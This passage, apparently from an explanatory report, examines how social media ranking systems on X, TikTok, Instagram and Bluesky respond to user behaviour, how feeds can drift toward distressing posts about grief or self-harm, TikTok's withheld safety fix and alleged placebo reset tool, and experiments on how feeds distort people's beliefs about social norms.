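| Values that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

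In a second study, the correlation with amplified values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Participants of both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that people like and share posts that fit their values but sometimes reply to posts that offend them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but X gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post about border security, the feed may show her more of them, and she may argue with those too. On this account, the feed reflects what users do but gives the most weight to the behaviour that fits their values least.

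Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't confirm this explanation. They analysed only 961 interactions from 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them. Bier, X's former head of product, has since given the explanation some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said X knew that angry replies led people to see more of the posts that angered them. He said that in July 2026 X made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, and that this cut "ragebait" to roughly a tenth. If so, the feed that Epstein and colleagues measured in 2024 had more ragebait than today's.

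*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, overstates the result. It reports that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with than with posts they find palatable. The data show nearly the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the interactions.

The total number of likes, reposts and replies that posts received from everyone on X also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking system learns from the whole population, so a user could get posts she doesn't want because other people engage with them, even if she never replies to anyone.

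### Whether to believe what people say

A man may say in a survey that he wants long history documentaries and then skip every one he is shown. Economists have usually trusted behaviour over answers for this reason. The gap between clicks and answers might exist only because people describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer they think will impress the researcher.

This objection does not explain the Twitter audit very convincingly. If participants had been trying to look good, they would probably have turned down attacks on their political opponents as well as attacks on their own side, but the feed built from their answers contained about as many attacks on opponents as Twitter's did. Milli and colleagues also describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. If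 the answers were only for show, using them should not have that effect.

The objection is stronger against the study of values. Someone may rate caring highly because it seems admirable, and even people who sincerely hold a value may not want posts that express it. A woman who cares deeply about nature may want to read about a new oil pipeline, and a man who places little value on tradition may want to know what traditionalists are arguing. Reposts, which other users can see, matched people's stated values best, perhaps because people use both partly to present themselves. The study did not analyse what people lingered on in private.

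An aspirational answer may still be worth acting on. The man who skips documentaries may sincerely wish he watched them. Filling his feed with documentaries would probably drive him away, but including a short one at the weekend might help him do what he says he wants. The company can't tell from his clicks or his answer which of these he would be grateful for.

### Telling the feed what to show

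Most platforms let users correct the feed, usually with a button such as "not interested". *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rarely use these controls and that the controls often don't work when used. The button also doesn't record a reason, so the system has to infer one. Someone who taps it on a post about an election may be tired of elections, of that author, or of being shouted at.

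Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave people more precise controls for setting how much weight the feed gave to each of a range of values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. A person who uses controls like these has to decide what matters before any particular post can tempt them.

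CTRL-Rec lets people make requests in ordinary language, such as asking for respectful posts from a different point of view. The system adds one term to the usual ranking formula:

score = engagement score + weight × how well the item fits the request

A large weight gives priority to what the user asked for, and a small one leaves the ranking mostly to past behaviour. A language model would be far too slow to check every item against every request on a platform with billions of posts, so Carroll and colleagues had one judge 220,000 simulated cases and trained a faster system to imitate its judgements. The faster system matches requests to items much as X gathers candidate posts, so a request can bring in items that would never otherwise have been candidates. Many earlier tools could only reorder the items already there.

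Carroll and colleagues tested the system on films because they couldn't get a large, current collection of social media posts with engagement data. When they asked for "movies with a green ogre", the first two results were Shrek films and the third was *Kung Fu Panda*. In a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied with the system than with ordinary filters, and they engaged just as much. That is encouraging, but 19 film enthusiasts in a study are not much like the millions of people who scroll through social media. People also choose films more deliberately than they choose the next post, so the gap between what they click and what they say they want may be smaller for films.

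If such tools work, people could use them to shut out everyone who disagrees with them. Milli and colleagues found this risk when they ranked tweets by stated preference. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds that only repeat people's own values to them would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspects that many people would ask for variety if they thought about it.

### Training the feed by behaving differently

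Even without better controls, some people who know that the system tracks what they do will watch a video to the end or like it to get more of the same. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a user who engages with a niche subject more than she feels like at the time because she wants it to appear in her feed later. Her behaviour then reflects a considered wish, so the feed should show her more of that subject.

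In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what other people saw. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by authors from marginalised groups whose work they believe the app suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically how such a campaign could succeed. A recommender with limited data learns the most common patterns of taste and may miss a small group whose tastes are very different, so it gives that group whatever is popular. If enough mainstream users engage with a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to detect, and the small group gets better recommendations. If the mainstream users engage too much, the system may misclassify them as members of the small group and give them worse recommendations.

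To test the idea, they simulated a campaign using data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. Recommendations improved considerably for the readers the campaign was meant to help, with little loss of accuracy overall. However, 80 percent of the fans of the most popular books took part in the simulation, a share few real campaigns could expect. In the model, the protest also benefits a platform that aims for engagement, because the protesters interact with more posts than they otherwise would.

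Training one's own feed requires more self-control. Someone who sees a false claim about a vaccine may want to correct it for other readers. But X's ranking weighs replies so heavily that the correction may bring him more posts of the same kind. To get the feed he wants, he may have to leave the claim unanswered.

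## Emotionally charged posts at vulnerable moments

Training a feed takes attention and self-control, and people have less of both when they are grieving, ill or very low. At such times, a post they would normally scroll past can also upset them badly. The ranking system learns from what they do then just as it does at any other time.

### Lasting and passing vulnerability

People can be vulnerable for years, for instance because of an eating disorder or long-term depression, or for a few days or weeks after a death, a break-up or a run of sleepless nights. The two overlap, since a person with long-term depression also has better and worse days.

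Surveys suggest that both matter. Molly Rose Foundation's *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder* reports on 1,897 British pupils aged 13 to 17. Among those with low wellbeing, 68 percent had seen high-risk posts on these subjects in a single week. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026) surveyed about 5,300 people, nearly all of whom had harmed themselves. When asked how seeing or sharing such posts affected them, 53 percent said it depended on their emotions at the time, 35 percent said their mood worsened, and 1.5 percent said it improved. Children who took part in research for Ofcom's *Experiences of children encountering online content relating to eating disorders, self harm* described seeing more of this material at night.

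A company can protect some people with lasting vulnerabilities by setting stricter defaults for groups such as under-18s. Those defaults would not protect a 60-year-old man in the first month after his wife's funeral. He has never been ill, and until last week his account was full of cycling videos.

### How ranking can follow a low mood

One evening this man's feed includes a video of someone reading out a late wife's last birthday card, and he watches it twice. The software records an unusually long watch and raises its estimates for similar videos, including ones that other viewers of the clip spent a long time watching. Some are about bereavement, and others are about loneliness or insomnia. The system can do this using only patterns in what people watch, without a category for grief or an estimate of his mood.

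A simplified rule shows how quickly this could build up. Imagine that the app updates his feed once a day, and that tomorrow's share of sad videos equals the share of his viewing time that they took up today. If he watches each sad video r times as long as each of the others, then

odds of a sad video tomorrow = r × odds today

where the odds are the share of sad videos divided by the share of all the rest. Starting from a feed in which 5 percent of videos are sad, the share grows like this:

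| Time he spends on a sad video | At the start | After 5 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer than on others (r = 1.1) | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 40 percent longer than on others (r = 1.4) | 5% | 22% | 60% |

If he feels better on the tenth day and starts watching every video for the same length of time, r becomes 1 and the sad videos' share stays at 60 percent. It falls only once he watches them for less time than the others. Under this rule, a passing mood could affect a feed after the mood has ended. Real systems also try out new topics, space out similar posts and use other signals, so their feeds may shift less and recover sooner.

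None of these videos has to break a rule, so a moderator who checks posts one at a time would have no reason to remove them. X's ranker also scores each post separately. But while one video about widowhood may comfort him, two hundred in a week may convince him that nobody recovers. Limiting the run takes more knowledge of what posts are about than causing it does, because the company needs software that can recognise a theme and count how many posts on it each user has seen.

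### Targeting, drift and searching

A feed can fill with distressing posts for at least three reasons, and different evidence would support each. A company might identify unhappy people and show them such posts to keep them watching. The feed might drift toward these posts without anyone intending it, as in the example. Or users might look for such posts, and the ranking system would then supply more.

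| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | Company documents or code showing that staff used estimates of mood to select distressing posts |
| Unintended drift | Sad posts increase after a user lingers on a few, with no earlier search, and the same happens to test accounts that only linger |
| The user's own searching | Searches or follows on the theme come before the recommendations |

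A feed's recommendations and a user's searches can combine. A girl may linger on a sad video, get more of them, search for the subject, and then get many more. A survey about her past month cannot establish the order of these events, but the app's records could. Researchers could also turn off personalisation for a random half of a group of volunteers. Any difference in how many distressing posts the two halves see would be due to personalisation, though some of it might still reflect earlier searches.

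A company may also discover drift and allow it to continue, which is the position TikTok is now in. Philosophers can disagree about whether knowing of the risk makes the design manipulative, but that knowledge at least changes what the company can say in its defence.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting, which could be harmful when people watched them repeatedly. In August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing a confidential company document, reported that TikTok had withheld the change from 10 percent of its US users, or about 15 million people. TikTok used them as a comparison group, partly to see whether the safer feed reduced use of the app. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville,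 2026) quotes the document's description of the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

One of the 15 million was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok placed him in the group at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. The company reviewed his account in March 2023, after Businessweek asked it about teenagers' safety. It found that he had viewed 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Seventy-three percent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10 percent did break them. The reviewers wrote that the company's safeguards against repetitive feeds had been switched off for him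 "by design".

These figures show the limits of moderating posts one at a time. If TikTok had caught every video that broke its rules, it would have removed about 750 and left about 5,500 on sad or troubled themes.

TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful posts. According to The Next Web, it also said that the test was routine and that it had since refined its methods. In May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok had told Congress in writing that it did not believe using its platform had caused users to take their own lives. Nasca's parents sued that year. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and an appeal is pending.

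On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok a letter with 13 questions (US Senate, 2026). They asked why the company had included minors, how it had measured the results, and how the two groups had differed, and they wanted answers by 1 September. TikTok did not respond when Carville asked about the letter. Two October articles on the case, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) and *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Claims Journal, 2026), do not mention a reply.

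Companies routinely withhold a change from a random group of users, and there is good reason to do so even with a safety feature, because well-meant changes can backfire, as the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied did. The stronger criticism is of how TikTok designed the test. A former leader of one of its trust and safety teams, who had not known about the test at the time, told Bloomberg that the comparison group was too large and should have excluded minors and material such as suicide videos. TikTok's own reviewers recommended cutting the group to less than 1 percent of users and the test to seven days. They added that even 1 percent would leave at least 1.8 million people in the United States without the update.

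### What the comparison data could show

Blackburn told Carville that Nasca had been a happy boy with no mental health problems until his feed filled with posts about depression and suicide. The record of his account cannot show whether the feed caused his death. Suicide usually has several contributing causes, and nobody can observe what would have happened to him with the safeguard on. We would expect a feed full of sad videos if the videos lowered his mood, if his mood had already fallen for another reason and he was lingering on videos that matched it, or if both happened.

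TikTok chose him at random, so it did not put him in the comparison group because he was unhappy. But this doesn't tell us how different his feed would have been with the safeguard, which may have worked well or hardly at all.

The company's data could answer that question, at least on average, by showing whether people with the safeguard saw fewer sad videos than the comparison group, or fewer in a row. If the safeguard greatly reduced these runs, the comparison would be some of the best evidence anywhere that a company can interrupt drift. If it made little difference, withholding it did less harm than the senators assume, but TikTok had also announced a safeguard that didn't help people much.

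Effects on users would be harder to find. TikTok wanted to measure use of the app, and it may have no record of anyone's mood unless it also surveyed people. Deaths are so rare that even a huge experiment could miss an effect. If 100 suicides were expected in a year among a comparison group of a million teenagers, chance alone could easily move the count by 20 in either direction, so researchers would struggle to detect an increase of less than about a fifth. They would also have to link accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. More common outcomes, such as sessions after midnight or answers to a short question about mood, could reveal much smaller effects.

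### The alleged placebo resets

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024, and a judge unsealed an updated complaint on 7 October 2026. It includes allegations about another set of experiments, involving "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations that some people use to escape distressing posts. According to the complaint, in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who tried to use the tool, including children and teenagers, a version that changed nothing. The company then compared them with people who got the working version to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. The state also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users it would reset them.

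A TikTok product manager quoted in the complaint objected that the feature was meant to give users transparency and control. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that," the manager wrote in an internal chat, according to Novak Jones. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. Claims Journal reports that the company confirmed in a court filing that some users keep the original version of the app during its tests, but denied that this makes the app less safe for them.

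A placebo group solves a research problem. People who press a reset button have already decided to change what they watch, so comparing them with people who never pressed it would confuse the effect of the button with the effect of the decision. But patients in a drug trial agree to the chance of receiving a placebo. If New York's account is right, these users did not, and some of them were trying to get away from material that distressed them. Those users might conclude that no setting would help.

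The allegation also weakens the defence that feeds give people what they want. Lingering on a sad video is ambiguous evidence of a preference, but pressing a button to clear one's recommendations is much clearer evidence, and users who did so allegedly got the same feed as before.

### The feeds of people who are already struggling

Reuters reported in October 2025 that Meta researchers, in an internal study, had surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined a sample of what Instagram had shown them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, posts related to body image and disordered eating made up 10.5 percent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether the posts caused the unhappiness, since teenagers who were unhappy with their bodies might have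 looked for such posts.

For *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (2024), Griffiths and colleagues collected records of about a million videos that TikTok had delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received 146 percent more videos focused on appearance and 335 percent more about dieting. They also received about 44 times as many videos that encouraged eating disorders, though these could still have made up a small part of their feeds.

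The videos TikTok delivered were more closely related to people's symptoms than the videos they liked were. This is some evidence that users had not simply asked for what they got. But likes are a poor record of choice, because a person can watch a dieting video three times without liking it. The result fits drift well, though some people may have searched for the subject long before the month began.

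Carole Leung and colleagues published research on personalised short videos and depressive symptoms in June 2026. According to Bayushkina (2026), in *Ученые объяснили феномен ухудшения настроения из-за алгоритмов социальных сетей* ("Scientists explain why social media algorithms worsen mood"), people with stronger symptoms more often saw negative videos about relationships, and their brains responded differently to these videos than to ordinary popular ones. Bayushkina's article presents this as showing that recommendations can intensify a person's emotional state. Leung was more cautious in a statement quoted by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. She said that the emotional content of a feed "is linked to" brain responses and depressive symptoms. Such a link could run in either direction. Simply Psychology's *Social Media Content Choices & Depressive Symptoms*, a summary of research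 by Brimmel and colleagues (2024) on which posts adolescents intend to choose, notes that depression could itself lead people to seek out negative material.

Leung and colleagues prefer teaching young people to manage their feeds to setting blanket limits on screen time. They suggest engaging with creators who post positive material and resetting an account when its recommendations become stale. Researchers whose work appears in the University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* have developed Mind Your Feed, a school programme with a similar aim. Such advice depends on the controls working, and if New York is right, a teenager who tried to reset their TikTok feed in 2023 might have pressed a button that had no effect.

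### Test accounts in Mexico

Test accounts avoid one of these problems because a new account has no mood or history. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, the research company Revealing Reality and Mexico's National Institute of Public Health used such accounts to audit TikTok, Instagram and X. They interviewed teenagers and built profiles that matched their interests and habits. Villegas (2026) reports in *Algoritmos de redes sociales empujan a adolescentes hacia contenido cada vez más sensible* ("Social media algorithms push teenagers towards increasingly sensitive content") that the profiles were active for less than an hour in total over 12 days.

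One profile engaged with posts about mental health. Its feed first showed emotional or reflective posts, then posts about sadness, loneliness and low self-esteem. Within 40 minutes of total activity, it showed a video that referred directly to suicide, with no warning or visible offer of support, and posts about self-harm followed. Other profiles' feeds changed in similar ways, from sexual posts to more explicit ones and from violent posts to graphic images of crimes.

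This audit is the most direct evidence here that a feed can move from mild posts to distressing ones in response to behaviour alone. Besides lingering on posts, though, the profiles liked posts, followed accounts and searched, and the researchers found that searching could speed up the change. The audit therefore shows the combined effect of drift and searching. To separate them, researchers could run pairs of accounts that watch the same videos for the same length of time, with only one of each pair allowed to search. They would need many pairs to learn how often a feed changes in this way.

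### Self-harm posts that users did not look for

In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026) examined how teenagers come across posts about self-harm. They used a 2025 survey of 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges in England. Of those who answered the question about exposure, 34.5 percent had seen such posts in the past month (42 percent of girls and 24 percent of boys).

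The pupils who had seen such posts could tick more than one route:

| Route | Share of exposed pupils |
|---|---|
| It appeared in the feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% |
| It was part of unrelated content | 23.5% |
| Accidental encounter, such as a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Someone shared it with them | 8.1% |
| They searched for it | 7.5% |
| Other | 15.1% |

The University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026) emphasises that two thirds of the pupils who had seen self-harm content had seen it through algorithmic suggestions. That is about 23 percent of all the pupils who answered. More than half of the exposed pupils had seen such posts only once or twice in the month. About 6 percent of all pupils had seen them "several times", and the argument about harmful runs of posts applies mainly to this group.

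Pupils who searched for the posts tended to see them more often. Among those who had only seen them unintentionally, 59 percent had done so just once or twice, compared with 30 percent of those who had only searched. Searchers also had worse mental health. A pupil whose depression score was one standard deviation higher had 1.5 times the odds of having had only unintentional exposure, rather than none, and 2.3 times the odds of having only searched. These odds take account of age, loneliness, bullying and several other differences between pupils.

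Bear and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which searching leads the system to recommend more posts on the subject. They also suggest that engaging with posts about body image or distress might bring self-harm posts to pupils who never searched for them. But they describe such explanations as "largely theoretical", because platforms don't disclose how this part of their systems works. A one-off survey also cannot show whether low mood came before or after the posts.

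The survey also doesn't show how harmful the posts were. Bear and colleagues defined self-harm content broadly and did not ask whether pupils had seen graphic images, an account of recovery or advice on getting help. In an earlier round, in 2023, about two thirds of pupils who had searched for such content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support or meeting others with similar experiences. A platform that blocked every such search would also keep these pupils from finding help. The count may also miss some pupils who searched, because Bear and colleagues asked whether pupils had "come across" such posts, which sounds accidental.

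Revealing Reality's (2025) survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, also found that children were more likely to see potentially harmful posts in recommended feeds than through search or direct messages. Exposure to milder and more serious material often overlapped. Of the children who had seen posts encouraging or promoting suicide or self-harm, 34 percent also frequently saw posts about feeling sad, down or lonely. This pattern could result from feeds drifting from milder to more serious material or from lonely children's own choices.

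The first survey took place a few weeks before new child safety rules under the UK's Online Safety Act came into force in 2025. Molly Rose Foundation (2026) repeated it in April and May 2026 and found little change. Around half of girls had seen high-risk posts in the past week, two percentage points fewer than before. The British government has since announced that it will ban social media for under-16s next year.

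### Whether these posts make people feel worse

*How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* surveyed 1,831 people who had seen posts about self-harm or suicide. Sixty-three percent said the posts had worsened their mood, 3 percent said the posts had improved it, and almost 30 percent said they had done neither.

Answers about behaviour vary far more between studies. In the Australian survey, about one in six of those with a history of self-harm said they had harmed themselves as a result of something they saw online. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, about three quarters of those with such a history said what they saw had led them to harm themselves more severely. The questions and participants differed, and the gap is so wide that neither figure should be taken to represent vulnerable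 people in general. People may also misjudge why they did something, especially when they look back on a very bad time.

Experiments can get closer to establishing cause. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025) studied people who watched one-sided short videos for a week. Positive and negative videos had very different effects on their emotional state, and their behaviour and brain activity changed too. But the argument is mostly about people who are already at risk, and an experiment like this is much harder to justify with them. Researchers also can't infer the risk to them from studies of the average user, whose wellbeing may hardly change.

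Researchers could learn more by asking volunteers about their mood several times a day, through good and bad weeks, while recording what their feeds showed and what they searched for. If sad posts usually increased after a volunteer's mood dropped, the feed would be responding to the drop. If mood fell further after the posts increased, and fell less for volunteers whose apps limited runs of similar posts, the feed would also be making their mood worse.

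## Beliefs about what is normal

A girl who sees several posts about self-harm in a week may come to think that most people her age have tried it, even though she may feel no worse. Her belief is what psychologists call a descriptive norm, a belief about what most people do. An injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve of. The two can conflict, as when a man thinks that most of his colleagues look at their phones in meetings and that most of them find it rude.

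Norm misperception is the gap between what people think others do or approve of and what others actually do or approve of. Researchers can measure it by asking everyone in a group about themselves and about the rest of the group. If 30 percent of students say they are comfortable with heavy drinking, and students guess on average that 60 percent are, the misperception is 30 percentage points.

People misjudged what others think long before social media. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were. These misperceptions can also affect what people do. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in their Saudi Arabian study privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men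 who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

### Learning from a skewed sample

People usually have to estimate what is normal from the people they observe. This works well if those people are typical, but even an unranked feed is not a random sample of people.

In a hypothetical network where 1,000 people post, 30 of them each write ten hostile posts a day, and the other 970 each write one civil post a day.

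| | Hostile | Civil | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who post | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| Posts in a chronological feed | 300 | 970 | 24% |
| Views if ranking doubles the exposure of hostile posts | 600 | 970 | 38% |

A user who assumes that the share of hostile people equals the share of hostile posts would guess 24 percent on the chronological feed, about eight times the true figure of 3 percent. Ranking would raise the guess to 38 percent. Of that 35-point error, about 21 points come from differences in how often people post and would remain if the company switched ranking off. The error is larger if the user wants to know about everyone on the network, because including another 9,000 people who read but never post lowers the true figure to 0.3 percent.

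Counting accounts instead of posts helps only somewhat. If a user sees a random tenth of the day's posts on the chronological feed, she will come across about 97 of the civil posters and about 20 of the 30 hostile ones, because each hostile poster has ten chances to appear. She would then estimate that 17 percent of people are hostile.

All this assumes that people don't correct for how the feed selected its posts. One laboratory experiment suggests that they may not. According to PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, people learned to sort imaginary aliens into groups, some of them from examples that a personalised algorithm had narrowed. Those people made more errors when they later sorted new aliens. However, the participants had no information about the aliens beyond the examples, whereas social media users also know people offline.

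People's actual estimates can be further off than the invented ones. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans for *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Respondents thought about 43 percent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true figure was 3 percent, according to ScienceBlog's *A Handful of Toxic Accounts Are Warping How Americans See Each Other*. They also thought 47 percent of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5 percent had. Feeds may be only part of the reason. People tend to overestimate small percentages on many subjects, and news reports about toxic websites could have the same effect as toxic posts.

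Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why ranking would make such errors worse. People pay particular attention to information that is moral or emotional, or that concerns prestigious people or their own group. This habit is useful in a small community, where noticing who breaks the rules helps everyone cooperate. But ranking promotes posts containing such information, so people learn norms from a feed that overrepresents conflict.

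### Television and cultivation theory

From the late 1960s, the communication researcher George Gerbner made a similar argument about television. Violence was far more common in American television drama than in American life, and Gerbner thought that years of watching it would "cultivate" a view of the world that matched the screen. To test this, he and Larry Gross asked people questions in which one answer was closer to the world of television. For example, they asked whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in any given week was nearer to one in ten, the television answer, or one in a hundred. Heavy viewers gave the television answer more often than light viewers and were also less likely to say that most people can be trusted.

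The main criticism is that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in ways that could produce the same answers. In Toronto, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) found that people in high-crime areas watched more television and were more afraid of crime. When they accounted for neighbourhood crime rates, the overall link between viewing and fear almost disappeared. Later researchers combined many cultivation studies and found a consistent but small average correlation of about 0.09. Even if television caused all of it, viewing would explain less than 1 percent of the differences between people's beliefs.

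Cultivation theory is harder to apply to feeds in one respect, because hours of use are a poor measure of what people have seen. Gerbner could assume that American television viewers all saw much the same programmes, but two people who each spend three hours a day on TikTok may have hardly any videos in common. However, researchers can deal with the problem that Doob and Macdonald identified by randomly assigning people to different feeds, which nobody could do with national television.

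### Simulated feeds

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four such experiments, with 7,295 participants in total, on a simulated social media site. The researchers ranked political posts by different kinds of engagement, then asked participants how common it was for posts to be moral, emotional or in line with the participant's own political group.

Engagement ranking made angry posts more common in the feeds, and participants overestimated how often people posted them, as the sampling account predicts. Participants who overestimated the norm also said they would post more angry material themselves. This second finding is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the feeds but could not assign the beliefs. People who already wanted to post angry material might also assume that others do.

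The researchers also tried bridging-based ranking, which favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree. It reduced the amount of moral and emotional material, but participants then underestimated how common some of that material was. A calmer feed can also give people a false idea of what others are like. If a third of a town is furious about a new road, a councillor who relies on a feed that shows only what residents politely agree on will underestimate that anger.

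### An experiment on Bluesky

Participants in a simulated site know the invented community only through that site. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested the same ideas on people using a real network. They chose Bluesky, a site similar to X, because it lets outsiders build feeds, so they could write the ranking systems themselves instead of studying a company's secret one.

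They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and gave each person one of three feeds at random for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants had to log in twice a day and complete a survey every Sunday. The feeds were:

- **Engagement-based.** This feed favoured posts similar to those the user had engaged with before, and posts that were popular across Bluesky.
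- **Chronological.** This feed showed the newest posts from across Bluesky, instead of only those from followed accounts.
- **Diversified extremity.** This feed started from the engagement ranking but changed the order of political posts. It lowered posts by people who post more than five times in 24 hours and posts that software classified as toxic, and raised posts that software classified as constructive.

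The engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3 percent, so the 80 percent figure may apply only to outrage. Across Bluesky, nearly a quarter of posts were political and about 6 percent were toxic.

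Posts from strangers contributed most of the toxic material. At its peak, 15.8 percent of the posts that reached feeds through general popularity were toxic, compared with 10 percent of those from accounts the user followed.

### What the Bluesky users came to believe

Compared with people on the chronological feed, people on the engagement feed thought their own side disliked the other party more, especially after the election. This fits the sampling account, since they had seen more partisan outrage. Other experiments have tested whether feeds also change people's own feelings about the other party.

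The other results fit less well. Each week participants estimated what percentage of content on Bluesky was toxic political content. Before the election, people on the engagement feed gave estimates 3.75 percentage points lower than people on the chronological feed, although the engagement feed contained more of it. Their estimates for political posts were also lower, by 3.22 points. Neither difference was detectable after the election.

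Brady and colleagues' figures suggest a small gain in accuracy, although the researchers describe these results as a loss. They score accuracy as the estimated share minus the actual share, so zero is perfect. The chronological group scored about 33 on toxic posts, which means they greatly overestimated how common those posts were. The engagement group scored about 29, which is closer to the truth.

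The 33-point error is more striking than the difference between the feeds. It arose without engagement ranking, as did most of the error in the example of the 30 hostile posters. But frequent posting can't explain all of it, because the feed contained far too few toxic posts to produce an error that large. Hostile posts may be easier to remember than mundane ones, and many participants had probably spent years on other sites before they joined Bluesky. The software may also have missed posts that people would call toxic. Whatever the reason, people were not simply counting what their feeds showed them, and a modest change to those feeds had little effect on their estimates.

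### Seeing more hostility and expecting more disapproval

Brady and colleagues expected the engagement feed to make toxic posts seem more acceptable. Instead, when people estimated how appropriate others on Bluesky found such posts, those on the engagement feed gave estimates about 5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those on the chronological feed. The gap was similar before and after the election. Overall, the chronological group's estimates were fairly accurate, while the engagement group thought others were stricter than they actually were.

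The survey results show that users overestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, as Kellogg Insight reports. Northwestern University's article, however, quotes William Brady, who led the research, as saying that users "underestimated" it.

Brady attributes this to the criticism that toxic posts often attract. A user who sees an insult followed by forty angry replies learns that someone on the network posts insults and that many others object. The same posts could therefore make hostility look both common and unpopular. A researcher who measured only how common people thought hostility was would miss whether they also thought it was unpopular.

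The survey also suggests another explanation. People on the engagement feed themselves found toxic posts less appropriate, by about 4 points. They may have grown tired of the fighting and assumed that everyone else had too. If so, they were partly right, at least about others with the same feed. Measured against those people's views, their error would have shifted by only about 1 point, because the feed had changed the norm as well as beliefs about it. One of the journal's reviewers had warned of this possibility before the experiment began.

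The engagement feed did not detectably change how often people posted, liked or shared moral, emotional or toxic material. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with such material, which suggests that a small group produces much of the activity that ranking spreads.

### What the reviewers questioned

Nature accepted the plan for the experiment before the researchers collected any data, and later published the reviewers' comments on both the plan and the results. The experiment's weaknesses are therefore unusually easy to see.

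In Kellogg Insight, Brady presents the diversified extremity feed as a way to reduce the prominence of extreme users without making decisions about content. But the feed also ranked political posts lower if software classified them as toxic, so a fall in toxic posts was partly built into the design, as a reviewer pointed out. The researchers originally called the feed "representative", and Brady agreed to rename it when the same reviewer objected that it matched the network in only a few respects.

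The researchers had also designed the feed to favour constructive posts, but it contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. They found two likely reasons. First, about a tenth of the posts the software classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking promotes. Second, very frequent posters wrote a higher proportion of constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so ranking their posts lower removed some of both.

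People on the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than people on the engagement feed did, and logged in about as often. But they were no better at estimating how common toxic or political posts were. A reviewer suggested that the change to their feeds might have been too weak to show an effect. The researchers found that people whose feeds had changed more did not become more accurate. However, the amounts of change they compared differed by only about 2.5 percentage points, so a much larger change might still improve accuracy.

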